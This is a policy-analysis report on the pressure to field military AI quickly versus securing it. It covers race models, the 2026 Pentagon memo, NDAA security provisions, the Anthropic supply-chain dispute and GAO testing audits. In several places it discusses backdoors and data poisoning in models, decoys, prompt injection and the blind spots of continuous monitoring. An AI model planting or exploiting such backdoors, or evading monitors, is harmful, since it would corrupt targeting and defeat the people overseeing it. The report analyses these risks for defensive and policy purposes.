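A military could easily underestimate how often its systems are compromised. If it detects only half of the compromises, its records will show a rate of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.4. It is especially likely to miss backdoors and altered target lists.

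Rivalry alone therefore does not necessarily lead states to neglect security, because the owner of a compromised system suffers the harm and so has a reason to take care. That reason disappears when the owner underestimates the risk or never detects the damage. It can also be too weak even when the owner estimates the risk correctly, as in the case of 0.2.

### What the game leaves out

In the model, securing a system removes all of its risk, which no defence described so far can do. Suppose instead that security work only reduces *q* from 0.4 to 0.15. A state that secures first now has an expected loss of 1.5. Against a rival that secures, fielding early yields 4 and securing yields 3.5. Against a rival that fields early, the figures are 1 and 0.5. Fielding early is better in both cases, so both states do it again. An official who doubts that testers can find a backdoor therefore has less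 reason to wait for the test.

The game can also reproduce the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found. If a quick fix lowers the risk of early fielding from 0.4 to 0.25, fielding early becomes the better choice for each state, so both do it and each ends up with 2.5 instead of 5.

A bigger omission is that states may care less about how well they do than about how well they do compared with a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this with a rivalry coefficient, ψ. A state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Applied to the scores in the game, this makes fielding early the better choice whenever:

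qL < 3(1 + ψ)

With *q* at 0.4, two states that know the true risk would still field their systems early if ψ is above one third. With ψ at 1 and *q* at 0.55, they would do so even though each expected a score of −0.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI, uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which both sides race despite expecting a loss. Its model assumes that the two racers are identical and learn about safety at a fixed rate, so it can't show what happens when one side invests more in safety.

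The rival's gain from a compromise has the opposite effect. If a rival gains 10 whenever it compromises the state's system, a state with ψ at 1 minds that gain as much as an equal loss of its own. The state then switches to securing first at a *q* of 0.3 again. But the gain also gives the rival a reason to attack more often and to stay silent about any flaw it finds. The careful state in the earlier example would no longer want to correct its rival's estimate.

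The game's payoffs leave out harm to third parties. If each compromise also did 10 points of damage to allies or civilians, two states fielding early at a *q* of 0.2 would impose an expected 4 points on others without changing their own choices. Allies that share software have reason to object, but civilians near a misidentified target usually have no way to do so.

Expectations about the rival don't affect the choice either, because fielding early always adds the same 3 points. They matter more in the race experiment on falling behind. In that experiment, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe steps build up a risk that the company taking them, and no other, will lose everything it has earned, including the prize.

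The experimenters compared companies that always play safe with companies that never do. If unsafe play throughout carries less than about a 51.5 percent risk of ruin, unsafe play is the only equilibrium, and if the risk is above 92.1 percent, safe play is the only equilibrium. Between those thresholds, a company should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Governments in that middle range would gain a lot from inspections or credible promises, but in the illustrative game at a *q* of 0.2, these would achieve nothing unless somebody could also punish cheating.

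### Whether "arms race" is the right description

Two widely cited works shaped the debate about military AI and haste. Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018) warned that technological superiority is not the same as security, because militaries partly lose control of the complex technologies they adopt. Accidents, unexpected interactions and sabotage can all cause a new system to harm the military that uses it. Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019), on autonomous weapons, warned that a state worried about losing a fight at machine speed might hand over more decisions to machines or strike early in a crisis.

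Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that the competition in military AI is not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow unusually fast in response to each other, and Scharre considered spending on military AI too small to qualify. He still thought the competition might lead states to cut testing short for fear of falling behind, so he disagrees with Danzig and Horowitz mainly about whether to call it an arms race.

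The Belfer Center estimates that global military spending on AI doubled between 2022 and 2023, so whether there is an arms race may now depend on whether one looks at the growth in spending or its share of defence budgets. Emery-Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing competitions to build more of an existing weapon from competitions to develop a new technology. Rapid growth in spending is a much better sign of the first kind than of the second, in which the danger comes from poor testing. They describe the evidence linking even ordinary arms races to war as mixed.

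Calling the competition a race matters because officials may act on that description. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. It warns that leaders who falsely believe they are in a race could take risks they would otherwise refuse, and it recommends spending heavily on intelligence about China's AI. This advice is sensible if the rival turns out to be far behind, but if the two sides are level and small leads count for a lot, the models predict that the same intelligence would make both less careful.

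More intelligence also won't help if the two governments interpret it differently. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on strategy under uncertainty, points out that what one state considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another.

### The argument that delay is dangerous

Critics of slow procurement reply that an unready army is also insecure, and the Pentagon has adopted this view too. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) supports the argument with the example of the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and explodes. Independent trackers had counted roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Each drone costs $30,000 to $35,000, and the guns, radars and air-defence launchers it hits often cost millions.

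Ruzic attributes this to a habit of learning in combat. Sanctions denied Russia the best components, so it accepted technical risk, sent drones to the front and changed them when operators complained. The drones' maker responds within weeks to problems such as short range or weak communications, while Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. He argues that laboratory tests can't reproduce the countermeasures a real enemy will invent. He also reads two PLA Daily articles on "dissipative warfare" as a plan to exploit the time Western forces spend on human review and certification.

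The argument about learning is strong for flaws that are obvious in use, such as a lost radio link, because no test range would have produced every such failure. But Ruzic acknowledges that Russia's method makes its weapons less reliable and that secrecy hides how often they fail. The claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent for the Lancet drone comes from Russia, which makes it. The Lancet's record also reflects its low price and large numbers as well as its AI, so it is better evidence for cheap weapons and quick repairs than for fielding AI before securing it.

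Much of the delay he describes also has little to do with security. The longest reported time for an authorization to operate is 18 months, which is only 15 to 30 percent of a programme that lasts five to ten years. A government could save years by changing how it writes requirements and awards contracts, without cutting any security work.

The enemy also learns from a system's use in the field. Ruzic mentions the Bumblebee, an American-funded drone with AI guidance that had flown more than 1,000 combat missions in Ukraine by spring 2025. Russian specialists examined captured Bumblebees and praised the components. In the discovery race described earlier, fielding a system speeds up both sides' searches for its flaws. If both searches become twice as fast, the attacker is as likely as before to find a flaw first, and does so in half the time. The owner gains only if it learns more from the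 system's use than the enemy does.

The illustrative game can include the danger of delay. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that war breaks out while a state is still securing its system, and that a state caught without it loses 10 points. Securing first then carries an expected loss of 2 points. With *q* at 0.4, fielding early becomes the better choice for each state, but both end up with 1 point, when they could have had 3 by securing first. If the chance of war is 50 percent, the expected loss from securing first rises to 5, and two states that both do so get 0, so both do better by fielding early. In this game, the states do equally well by both securing first or both fielding early when the expected loss from being unready equals the expected loss from compromise, which here means a 40 percent chance of war.

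Officials will rarely be able to estimate the harm from delay and the harm from a compromise equally well. They can point to a missing capability in a budget hearing but not to a compromise that nobody has detected, so the comparison will tend to favour speed. They can more easily judge how large the loss from a compromise could be. A hidden flaw in a $35,000 drone may waste that drone and others of its type until somebody replaces the software, while the same flaw in a targeting platform that an entire service uses could mislead many headquarters on the same day. Ruzic's evidence comes from the cheap drone, and it gives much less support to deploying the platform quickly.

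## What governments have decided about speed and security

Officials must choose between speed and security, but they seldom know how much harm a delay or a compromised system would cause. The United States has been unusually open about its choice, which it set out in an order to the whole Pentagon and in a law that partly conflicts with the order. Such documents are good evidence of what leaders want and reward, but weaker evidence of what soldiers and contractors do.

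### American policy before 2026

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The "reliable" principle committed it to testing the safety, security and effectiveness of its AI throughout each system's life, but did not specify tests or deadlines. A year later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, warned that engineers had, with rare exceptions, treated the protection of AI systems as an afterthought. In the same report, the commission still urged the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025.

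### The memo of January 2026

Pete Hegseth heads the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. On 9 January 2026 he signed a strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) in which he called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". He told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gave no estimate of either risk.

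Several of his orders affect security directly:

- The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a "primary procurement criterion".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes authorizations to operate, and test and evaluation.
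- The AI office must report every month on how fast seven lead projects field their systems, and must rank other AI projects by speed and impact.
- Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

The memo mentions the security of AI only in passing. Hegseth wanted "rapid and secure" development of AI agents, technical standards for secure data centres, and data sharing "consistent with security guidelines". Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, in a speech that month, defined responsible AI as truthful AI "employed securely and within the laws". Security therefore remains a duty, but the memo sets no monthly measure of it. A project leader who holds back a model for two weeks of red-teaming will look slower in the next report than one who fields a model with an undiscovered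 backdoor.

Hegseth accepted models that may not pursue exactly what their operators want, which is different from accepting weak security against an opponent. Even a well-aligned detector can mistake a decoy for a gun. But the two problems overlap. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, points out in *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) that an attacker can cause misalignment on purpose. Testers who are used to tolerating odd behaviour as ordinary misalignment will also have less reason to suspect tampering. The board can waive checks for both problems.

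The board can't waive some requirements, such as Congress's rule that a major weapons programme must undergo operational testing before it enters full production. It can waive the department's own instructions, which contain many of the detailed checks on software.

Security is also an argument for the memo. Hegseth wants forces to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which would help them recover from attacks they have noticed, but much less from attacks they haven't.

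Two former Pentagon officials, Plumb and Horowitz (2025), had already called the choice between speed and responsible use false. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, they describe a programme to connect the data in American military headquarters. With users and engineers working side by side, it produced a first usable version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later. They argue that human oversight and clear accountability guard against catastrophic errors without holding back adoption. Their example shows that the Pentagon can move faster than usual and keep its rules. But they don't describe how the programme stood up to attack, and because it took two years, it provides little evidence about a 30-day limit.

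### How the services responded

Daily users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, grew from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports a Pentagon official's claim that the department integrated a version of Google's Gemini four days after its commercial release. Four days is too short to test a model in a field exercise with someone playing the enemy. Google may have given the Pentagon early access, however, and a chatbot for staff papers needs less testing than a targeting model.

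The Navy followed in July 2026 with a seven-page strategy to "weaponize" data and AI, which contains more than a dozen instructions (DefenseScoop, 2026). The strategy repeats Hegseth's judgement about imperfect alignment. Its main measure of success is "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to acting on it. Its five-stage cycle also includes access controls and testing, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. But unless somebody checks the data, a shorter cycle brings an enemy's decoys into the Navy's analysis as quickly as good data.

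The Decoder reports that the strategy also calls for language models that can run aboard ships that have lost contact with the shore. Such a ship can't receive a fix for a newly found flaw, although an intruder would also have more trouble reaching its models. Under the strategy, an "AI War Council" is to approve in advance how the rules on data sharing, classification and deployment will change in wartime. Deciding this in peacetime could be safer than improvising during a war, provided the council considers which checks the Navy must never drop.

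Officials responsible for networks sounded more cautious. At a conference in early 2026, Daniel Corbin of the Marine Corps said that putting systems onto a network too quickly could expose everything else on it, according to MeriTalk (2026). His team was certifying AI like ordinary information technology, despite worries that someone might manipulate a model after deployment. Using an existing procedure is quick, but this one was not designed to find a backdoor spread across a model's parameters.

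In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential instruction to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The announcement, reproduced by Soldier Systems (2026), said that existing programmes would continue. The office described its job as providing AI tools "at speed and scale". The announcement did not change the office's security duties, which come from Congress.

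### What Congress requires

The defence authorization act for 2026 became law three weeks before Hegseth's memo. Congress passes such an act every year to set military policy, and this one contains the most detailed American rules on the security of military AI.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (US Congress, 2025) requires a Pentagon-wide policy against tampering, prompt injection, model theft and attacks through suppliers, as well as staff training. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (US Congress, 2025) extends protection to contractors, covers data poisoning and insider threats, and requires the strictest measures for the most capable systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (US Congress, 2025) creates a team to develop a common method for assessing AI models, which the Pentagon must apply to its major AI systems. A separate committee must study advanced future AI and possible strategies to counter it,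 according to Harper (2025).

| Section | What the Pentagon must produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on gaps in AI security | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Security framework for AI contractors | None, only a progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1535 | Report on future AI and counter-AI strategies | 31 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Common assessment method | 1 June 2027 |
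| 1533 | Assessment of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

Under the memo, a model released on the day Hegseth signed it was supposed to reach users by 8 February 2026. Section 1533 of the law gives the Pentagon until January 2028, almost 23 months later, to assess the system that contains the model. Other approvals still apply in the meantime, but many systems will be in use before the common method for assessing them is ready.

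Section 1533 also covers fewer systems than its title suggests. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, so a recognition model used by a few dozen drone operators could fall outside the definition, however much harm a backdoor in it might do. The chief of the AI office heads the assessment team but also has to report on how fast projects field their systems, and so has a reason to want an assessment finished quickly if it would hold up a project.

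In section 1513, Congress left the trade-off between security and speed to the Pentagon, which must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks when it writes rules for contractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the rules will become part of the Pentagon's procurement regulations and its certification scheme for contractors. Until then, section 1513 binds the Pentagon but no company. An official who shares Hegseth's view of the risks could satisfy the law with fairly light requirements.

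Hegseth's board can't waive these sections because they are statutes. It might still waive particular tests that the Pentagon adopts to carry them out, since those would be departmental rules. But Congress has ordered the department to have such rules, so whether the board may waive any of them is a legal question, and the answer may depend on how many it waives.

The clearest prohibition is Section 1532, which forbids the Pentagon to use AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Officials may grant case-by-case exceptions for purposes such as research or counterintelligence. The ban is easy to apply because it depends on who made a model, not what the model does. But it offers no protection against an American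 model trained on text that a foreign agent planted on the web.

The act also requires American spy agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI according to risk, Lawfare reports. A Senate bill, S.4656, would go further on attacks through suppliers. It covers compromise of the data, cloud services or hardware behind a model supplied to the Pentagon, as well as infiltration by insiders. The bill is not law, but Congress could adopt similar language, or loosen the existing duties, in the defence authorization act for 2027.

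### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's best-known action on AI security in 2026 was against an American supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had passed an 18-month vetting process for secret work. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth then ordered in his memo that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. On 3 March 2026, days after talks broke down, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage a system.

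The security case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Claude might contain hidden backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during a military operation. Michael's office also runs the board that can waive security requirements.

Judge Rita Lin examined these claims in August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it can't see, change or switch off a model the Pentagon has deployed. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government dropped its claim about Anthropic's access to deployed models and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other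 "black box" AI model. Its remaining objection was that it didn't trust the company. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a different law, upholding a parallel designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court held that the one it applied also covers manipulation without malice, and that Anthropic could manipulate Claude because it trains the model and might supply updates. This account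 comes from Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis that criticizes the ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case.

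Michael's general worry was reasonable, because a company that trains a model could hide a backdoor in it that pre-deployment tests might not find. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the appeals judges called AI "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But the same risk applies to every company that supplies language models to the Pentagon. If hidden backdoors were the main concern, the remedy would be to test all their models for longer, yet Hegseth had just ordered all of them into service within 30 days.

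The government's conduct also suggests that it didn't fear sabotage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects military networks and spies on foreign ones, then used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's defences and in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. Using a model for that job would be dangerous if its maker were a saboteur. However, the NSA's use was officially "experimental", and an agency can isolate a tool it distrusts and check the flaws the tool reports.

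Meanwhile the Pentagon removed Claude from almost all its other systems, including Maven, and officials said that other companies' models had replaced it. In July the Air Force told contractors to strip Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to disregard the order for now. Replacing a model in a hurry is risky because each substitute needs testing in its new setting. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely so heavily on one company, which is true whether a supplier is hostile, bankrupt or unwilling.

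### NATO, Britain and China

NATO also chose speed when it bought its version of Maven, signing the contract in March 2025. The alliance said the purchase had taken only six months from the statement of its requirement, making it one of the fastest in its history, and that it planned to start using the system within 30 days. NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021, call for testing safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's. The alliance has published little about what tests Maven passed before its headquarters began using it. Buying a product that American forces already used probably saved some testing, but it also meant accepting any flaws the Americans had missed.

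Britain has published more of its rules. A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, JSP 936, sets out how defence staff should develop and use AI dependably. It requires them to assess the risks of each project and makes named senior officers responsible for compliance. The directive binds the ministry's staff but isn't a law that outsiders could enforce in court. In the same month the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with an initial £8.2 million, to bring intelligence agencies and universities together. The minister who announced it warned about Russia and spoke of staying ahead in a "new AI arms race", using a rival's activity as a reason to spend more on security. The £8.2 million is small compared with what armed forces spend on AI itself.

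China has published nothing comparable to Hegseth's memo. Probasco and colleagues studied purchasing requests from its armed forces, the PLA. These show what the PLA wants to buy but not what security checks a product must pass. The requests include uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence and target recognition on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder. Military healthcare is one known PLA use of DeepSeek's models, The Cipher Brief reports. The PLA may be starting where mistakes matter less, or it may only be less secretive about hospitals than about missile units.

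China's public statements on military AI favour caution. In a paper submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in 2021, China urged states to keep weapons under human control, improve the reliability of AI and avoid seeking absolute military advantage. The paper was addressed to other governments, and nobody outside China can check whether the PLA follows it. China has also accepted some delay to reduce its dependence on a rival. The US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy an advanced Nvidia chip, but The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing discouraged the purchases and that no chips had been delivered. Beijing's apparent motive was to support Chinese chipmakers, so this is better evidence of a long-term industrial plan than of concern about compromised hardware.

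### Whether a rival's pace justifies the hurry

In his memo, Hegseth refers to "adversaries" without naming China and says the United States is ahead. Other officials describe the competition in more alarming terms. Tomer Atzili, who works on advanced AI for the Navy, said at the conference MeriTalk covered that if the United States is slow, "our adversaries are going to lap us".

The available estimates don't support that for the models themselves. The Cipher Brief puts openly available Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and cites a broader estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. American experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer say six months or less. China may have better models that it keeps secret, so the true gap could be smaller.

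Longer security testing would reduce the American lead over China in fielding AI models. If the PLA could field a Chinese model on the day of its release, which is a generous assumption, and the United States took 30 days to field its own, an American lead of three to seven months would shrink to two to six. If the United States took 90 days, the lead would be zero to four months. The extra two months of testing could therefore use up anywhere from a third to all of the lead that remained after 30 days. But if the PLA needed a year to put a model into service, the United States would still be 12 to 16 months ahead after testing for 90 days.

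The case for the 30-day rule depends mainly on how fast the PLA can put AI to use, and outsiders know much less about that than about the models. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces generally need years to absorb AI, but a former American intelligence official quoted there says that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster. Both may be right. In that case, the most important work is connecting AI to clean data and trained staff, which saving a few weeks of security testing would do little to speed up.

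Chinese writers who urge the PLA to hurry have somewhat better evidence of their rival's pace, since American forces have used AI in a major war and American models are ahead. But this evidence doesn't show that skipping security would help China catch up.

American policy has also changed faster than the gap between the countries. In May 2026 President Trump dropped a draft order that would have made AI companies submit new models for a government safety review of up to 90 days, because his advisers feared it would help Chinese competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by August, after Mythos had alarmed officials, the administration was telling companies that it would review new models after all and would check, among other things, whether they could break into classified systems. China had not fallen noticeably further behind in those three months, but the government's view of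 the danger had changed. This suggests that the earlier decision rested at least partly on an underestimate of the risk and not only on China's pace. The review exempts open models, including most of the leading Chinese ones.

### Measures meant to ease the trade-off

Some measures could save time without giving up as much security. Since 2022, the Pentagon has offered "continuous authorization", in which an official approves a development team that uses secure methods and constantly monitors its software. The team can then release updates without applying for approval each time, as long as it keeps up the monitoring. Gaurang Dave, a Marine Corps technology officer, told the same conference that authorization is "not a finish line". Atzili wanted continuous tests for poisoned data and misalignment.

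Continuous monitoring works well against attacks that change how a system behaves, such as by causing a flood of false detections, but much less well against a backdoor that has not yet been triggered. Hegseth also wants military offices to accept one another's authorizations more readily. This avoids repeating paperwork, but a flaw that the first office missed will then spread without a second review.

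Replaceable components are another remedy. Hegseth told programme managers who buy AI to use open designs, with documented connections that let another company swap a part without the original contractor's help. A force could then discard a compromised model and keep the rest of its targeting system. The removal of Claude gives a rough idea of how long a replacement takes. The Pentagon allowed 180 days, and officials said in August, more than five months after the order, that they had nearly finished. That is quick for military purchasing, but slow for a unit that discovers a backdoor in the middle of a war. Open designs also carry a security risk, because the documentation helps any intruder who obtains it.

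In May 2025 the NSA and other American security agencies, with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published joint guidance on protecting the data behind AI. They recommended tracking where data came from, signing it digitally, encrypting it and watching for poisoned examples. Organisations can do much of this while a model is still in development, so it need not delay fielding by much. The guidance is binding only where a law, regulation or contract requires it, though parts of it could become compulsory for American contractors through section 1513.

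### International commitments

Agreements between states could reduce the pressure to deploy quickly, but the existing ones impose few requirements. More than 50 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Under the declaration, states should test the safety and security of military AI throughout its life, but it isn't legally binding, it has no inspectors, and China hasn't endorsed it. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain signed a further set of principles, and that the United States and China did not. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

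In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses one of the worst consequences of a corrupted system, but it doesn't stop corrupted data from reaching the person who decides. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a planned protocol between the two countries to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. He said talks were possible because the United States was in the lead, according to The Cipher Brief. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some Chinese officials had privately discussed forms of arms control for AI, though nobody knew how it might work.

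After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The announcement did not limit which systems either side may deploy, set a minimum time for testing, or include a promise not to interfere with the other side's military AI. A message through the channel might still keep one side from mistaking a malfunctioning drone for a deliberate attack, if the government that owns the drone notices the fault in time and is willing to admit it.

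## Official tests and audits of military AI

Auditors and testers examine what happened in particular programmes, so their findings are better evidence of practice than policies that set out what testing should happen. But these findings cover few programmes, and governments usually keep the most damaging details secret. Most of the public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.

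### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 October 2026, is an audit of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making its AI safe and trustworthy. The approach began with five ethical principles in 2020. A 2021 memo added six "tenets", which call for oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts as the five armed services and five agencies or commands, including Cyber Command. Eisner's NPR story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the projects included weapons for recognising targets and for defeating camouflage.

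| Finding | Does it concern attack by an adversary? |
|---|---|
| Six of ten officials had identified risks in operational use | Possibly, since the question covered risks of every kind |
| Four of ten said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets | Indirectly, since the tenets include verification |
| Three of ten didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding | Indirectly, since monitoring would reveal some attacks |
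| The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts | No |

None of these findings measures how well a system would withstand an attack. GAO opens its report by warning that America's adversaries are investing heavily in AI, but it describes this as a threat to global security, not to the Pentagon's own models. An official who reported a risk might have meant an attack, such as decoys or poisoned data, or an ordinary failure, such as a camera that doesn't work in fog.

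The four officials who had identified no risks may be more worrying than the six who had. Every detector makes mistakes, so a team that has found no risks probably hasn't looked hard enough or hasn't yet had anything to test. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. That may also explain some of the missing requirements. Missing requirements are more serious in a mature project, because the contractor builds to the requirements and the test team checks the product against them. If no requirement says that a detector must withstand altered markings, it can pass its official tests without anyone testing it on them.

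Monitoring has the clearest connection with attacks because it can show that a detector has suddenly started missing trucks, though it cannot reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

Bot Mutiny reports an Air Force complaint that commercial suppliers disclose too little about their models' data and algorithms. A team can't trace poisoned data to its source if the supplier won't disclose that source. Bot Mutiny also reports that the Marine Corps said it had no Responsible AI tools on classified networks, which is troubling because those networks carry the targeting systems that an opponent would most like to corrupt.

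GAO's survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), though GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026. The gaps therefore existed before the Pentagon gave suppliers' newest models a 30-day deadline, and the survey cannot show whether Hegseth's January 2026 memo made security worse. A second survey of the same ten projects would show whether the gaps have since widened.

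The sample was also small, with ten projects making up fewer than 3 percent of the 378 AI projects that officials counted in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO warned against generalizing the results to the whole department. Even if it had chosen the ten at random, three uncertain answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

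### The office in charge of Responsible AI

GAO also found, without relying on the survey, that the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still incomplete in April 2026, four years after the department adopted the plan.

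A working council where the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The gap matters for security because a flaw the Navy finds in a commercial model may also be present in an Army system.

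GAO asked the Pentagon to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both, but as of 22 October it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR. Neither recommendation requires testing a model against an attack. A fully staffed division might still help, since officials told GAO that the division's job was to build trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring".

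GAO and the Pentagon's 2022 plan both argue that such work speeds adoption, because troops are more willing to use a system they trust. The general who declined to rely on AI for drone video because it was inconsistent lacked that trust. But trust helps only if the tests are sound, because a detector that passes a test in which no enemy attacks it may be adopted faster and still be easy to fool.

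### The independent test office

The armed services run their own tests, and a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the most important ones and tells Congress whether new weapons work. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026), GAO asked whether this office could keep up as weapons are fielded faster. The report covers weapons in general, so its figures aren't specific to AI.

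In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. Many of the 126 posts were already vacant. A defence official said that 94 people worked there before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Hegseth argued that redundant functions in the office slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

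Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports the consequences that GAO found. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

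If the 45 posts are all civilian, each civilian now covers roughly 3.8 programmes, up from 3.2. The increase is modest only because the office stopped overseeing a third of its programmes. This estimate also excludes the lost contractors, who did part of the work. Staff told GAO that they were covering weapons outside their expertise.

Several of the changes affect defence against an opponent. Staff pointed to a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, and the reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. But the office also set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most other units. The office may therefore have become relatively better at checking for computer intrusion and worse at checking how jamming affects a drone. An exercise that combines jamming with decoys needs both kinds of expert.

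The largest gap is in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for prototypes that skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 projects on this track, although it had received $10.6 million two years earlier to expand that work. The law doesn't explicitly give the office authority over the fast track. The office's staff told GAO they feared the services could use the track to avoid tests the law requires for ordinary programmes.

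GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not report a case of this happening, but that is weak reassurance because fewer testers would find fewer faults.

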